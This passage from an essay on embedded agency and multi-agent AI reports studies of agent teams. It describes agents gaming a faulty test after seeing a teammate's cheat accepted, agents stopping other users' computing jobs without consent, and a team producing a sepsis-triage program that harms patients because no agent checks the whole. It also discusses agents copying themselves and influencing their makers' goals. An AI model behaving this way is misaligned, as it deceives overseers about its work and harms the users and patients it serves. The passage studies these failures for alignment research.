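Merging copies is worse, because the framework requires one history to learn from. If the operator combines two of the programs a week later and keeps both sets of memories, the result has two pasts. Deleting a copy is also a problem, because the copy's history would break off in the same way whether the operator deleted it or the universe ended. When a program in the framework stops before it has written the next action or percept, Meulemans and colleagues interpret this as the end of the universe, including the agent, but deleting one copy leaves the rest of the world running.

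The framework handles copies that meet as separate players. It can represent the twin Prisoner's Dilemma with a prior that gives almost all its weight to universes in which both players follow the same policy. But it lacks an account of a copy as one of several futures of the same agent.

Philosophers have long used thought experiments to debate what a person about to split in two should expect, and Demski and Garrabrant include reasoning about one's own place as an observer among the problems of embedded world-models. They also ask whether Emmy should act as if she were controlling two robots if a second one had the same code and experiences. Still, this seems the strongest of the five candidates, because a program can actually be split with one command, and the theory's basic object, a single history, cannot represent the split.

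### A reward that somebody else supplies

Each percept in the framework still includes a reward. The agent can model itself as part of the universe, but like AIXI, it cannot have the goal of making diamonds. Ontological crises therefore do not appear in this embedded model either, which is further evidence that the reward signal hid them in the dualistic one.

A model that replaces the reward with a fixed preference about the world can show ontological crises, but it still assumes that the agent knows what it is supposed to want. Demski and Garrabrant describe a successor that must learn or respect the goals of a maker who is "stupid, manipulable, and not even using the right ontology". If the successor learns those goals by watching how its maker reacts, it may be able to influence the reactions and therefore the goals it learns. An agent with a given reward can't face this difficulty, because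 it can't be wrong about its goal.

Alignment researchers already study this problem as *value learning*. They also study *corrigibility*, the problem of getting a successor to accept later corrections. The assumption leaves both questions out of the model.

The framework assumes that each agent has exactly one stream of rewards, which avoids the question of how to count rewards when an agent copies itself. An agent that maximizes its own reward has to know which rewards are its own. If two copies each receive a reward of 1, the agent's total could be 1 or 2. If the total is 2, the agent has a reason to make as many copies of itself as it can.

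### One agent at a time

AIXI's optimality and the equilibria of Meulemans and colleagues concern how well each agent does for itself, not what a group of agents achieves. Similarly, developers often test a single model with a single user. In Anthropic's simulated consulting and software firms, teams of agents found more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. Anthropic concluded that alignment research must "move beyond the single-agent assumption". Three later studies from the fall of 2026 show in more detail what researchers can miss when they make that assumption.

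Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared one coding agent with teams of nine agents running on the same model. In each team, a project manager divided the job among eight coders, who couldn't message each other. The job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal.

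The agents' goals were to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but they could not meet both. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95 percent of them means treating at least 27 people for $108,000, which exceeds the total budget of $100,000. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower in teams than as a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A small gap on one task therefore does not guarantee a small gap on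 another.

Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, whether any noticed that it would harm patients, and whether any tried to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviors reduced the gap to about 4 points. The researchers attribute the gap largely to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each coder keeps to its own part and nobody looks after the whole program. The evidence is weaker for the news task, where the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

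The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help.

Those agents all worked toward the same goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that serve different users but draw on a shared resource. Across 77 scenarios, it compares a single agent that serves everyone, called a *coordinator*, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share a nightly computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers need their fixes merged before a deadline, and in a third, urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table shows the average results for two Claude models when the team's agents could send each other messages. The first two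 rows give a percentage of the best achievable value, and the last gives the share of urgent patients seen on time where the patients they displaced also got new appointments.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

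Many agents did nothing. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents had the opposite fault, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a group can score well even when its agents treat individual users badly.

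In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. One user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honored it about twice as often as the teams did. The request nearly always reached the agent responsible for ordering, but that agent often placed the order before reading it. Paliskara and colleagues reran the teams' failed attempts with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the agents honored the request in 73 percent of these reruns, compared with 46 percent of reruns without the rule.

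A coordinator's access to every user's information explains only part of the difference. In the clinic scenarios where a patient's details arrived over several calls, at least one Opus 5 agent eventually had every relevant fact in 80 percent of the cases that the team missed. Better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's overall success rate at the clinic from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, well above the coordinator's.

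*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined whether bad behavior spreads from one agent to another. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution fails. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that just returns the answer the test expects. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

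Most experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 percent cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work. Rejecting the cheats reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34 percent of the agents that saw them in the record still cheated.

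To study larger groups, Vaid connected 256 agents in a network where each saw the work of six neighbors, and made one agent cheat in every round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12 percent of the agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without warnings. In small teams, however, a warning did little once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82 percent of the agents still cheated.

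Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the effect. It reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. The habit also did not always carry over to new problems. Within a single conversation, 70 percent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

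### Familiar problems in unfamiliar groups

Researchers in other fields studied these problems first, as they did with mutual prediction. Srinivasan and colleagues take the idea of diffused responsibility from experiments of the 1960s, in which people were slower to help in an emergency if they thought others were present. Vaid draws on research showing that people break a rule more readily after seeing others break it with approval. Economists have long studied how people who share a limited resource can leave everyone worse off.

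They are also easier to state than the four problems of embedded agency. An ordinary dualistic agent can perceive that a teammate's cheat was accepted and respond to it. When Vaid told 68 lone agents, in one sentence, that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of them cheated. A tester could therefore find this weakness in a single agent by trying the right input, but testers who judged agents alone had little reason to try it. The remedies are also ordinary, such as naming someone to take charge or reading messages before ordering, whereas nothing so simple has solved the five-and-ten problem.

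Groups of AI agents do not necessarily behave like groups of people, though. Ezaki and colleagues also formed 24 mixed groups of agents and human drivers, and found that people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups with 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes, compared with 44 for the people. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a related failure, in which agents leave some spare capacity unused even though they share the same evidence of it.

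People differ, so a crowd spreads out to some extent even when everyone hears the same warning, but agents running on the same model may all draw the same conclusion. Meulemans and colleagues hope that similar agents can use their similarity to coordinate with little communication. That works in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players should do the same thing, but on the roads the agents needed to do different things. An agent that understood this might flip a coin and expect the others to do the same, which is roughly what a reflective oracle would arrange.

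Among these findings, what happens when the members of a group are nearly the same agent therefore seems new. The question arises only when we drop both the assumption that there is a single continuing agent and the assumption that an agent is judged alone. Economics and psychology help less with this question because they study groups of different people.

### The theorist outside the problem

The last assumption to remove is the theorist's outside point of view. Demski and Garrabrant note that whoever writes down a decision problem has already separated the agent from the world. In the five-and-ten problem, for example, the theorist can replace the agent with a different program, compare the payoffs, and conclude that an agent that takes the $10 does better. The answer seems obvious because the theorist is outside the problem, like Alexei, while the agent is inside it, like Emmy.

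Other embedded models depend on the same outside view. Orseau and Ring ask which string of bits would be best to place on the universe's tape, a question posed from outside the tape. Meulemans and colleagues can say that an agent has a grain of truth only because they can compare its beliefs with the true universe.

Assuming that the designer stands outside the agent is often harmless. An engineer who designs a thermostat is outside it and can compare one design with another. But designers are part of the world too, and other people may be reasoning as they do. Suppose two companies are building agents to negotiate with each other, and their engineers have the same training and use the same methods. If the negotiation has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, each team will judge a defecting agent to be better, whatever the other team builds. Both teams then build defectors and do worse than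 if both had built cooperators. The engineers have compared agents from the outside, as the theory recommends, but they are in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma because their shared training and methods lead them to the same choice.
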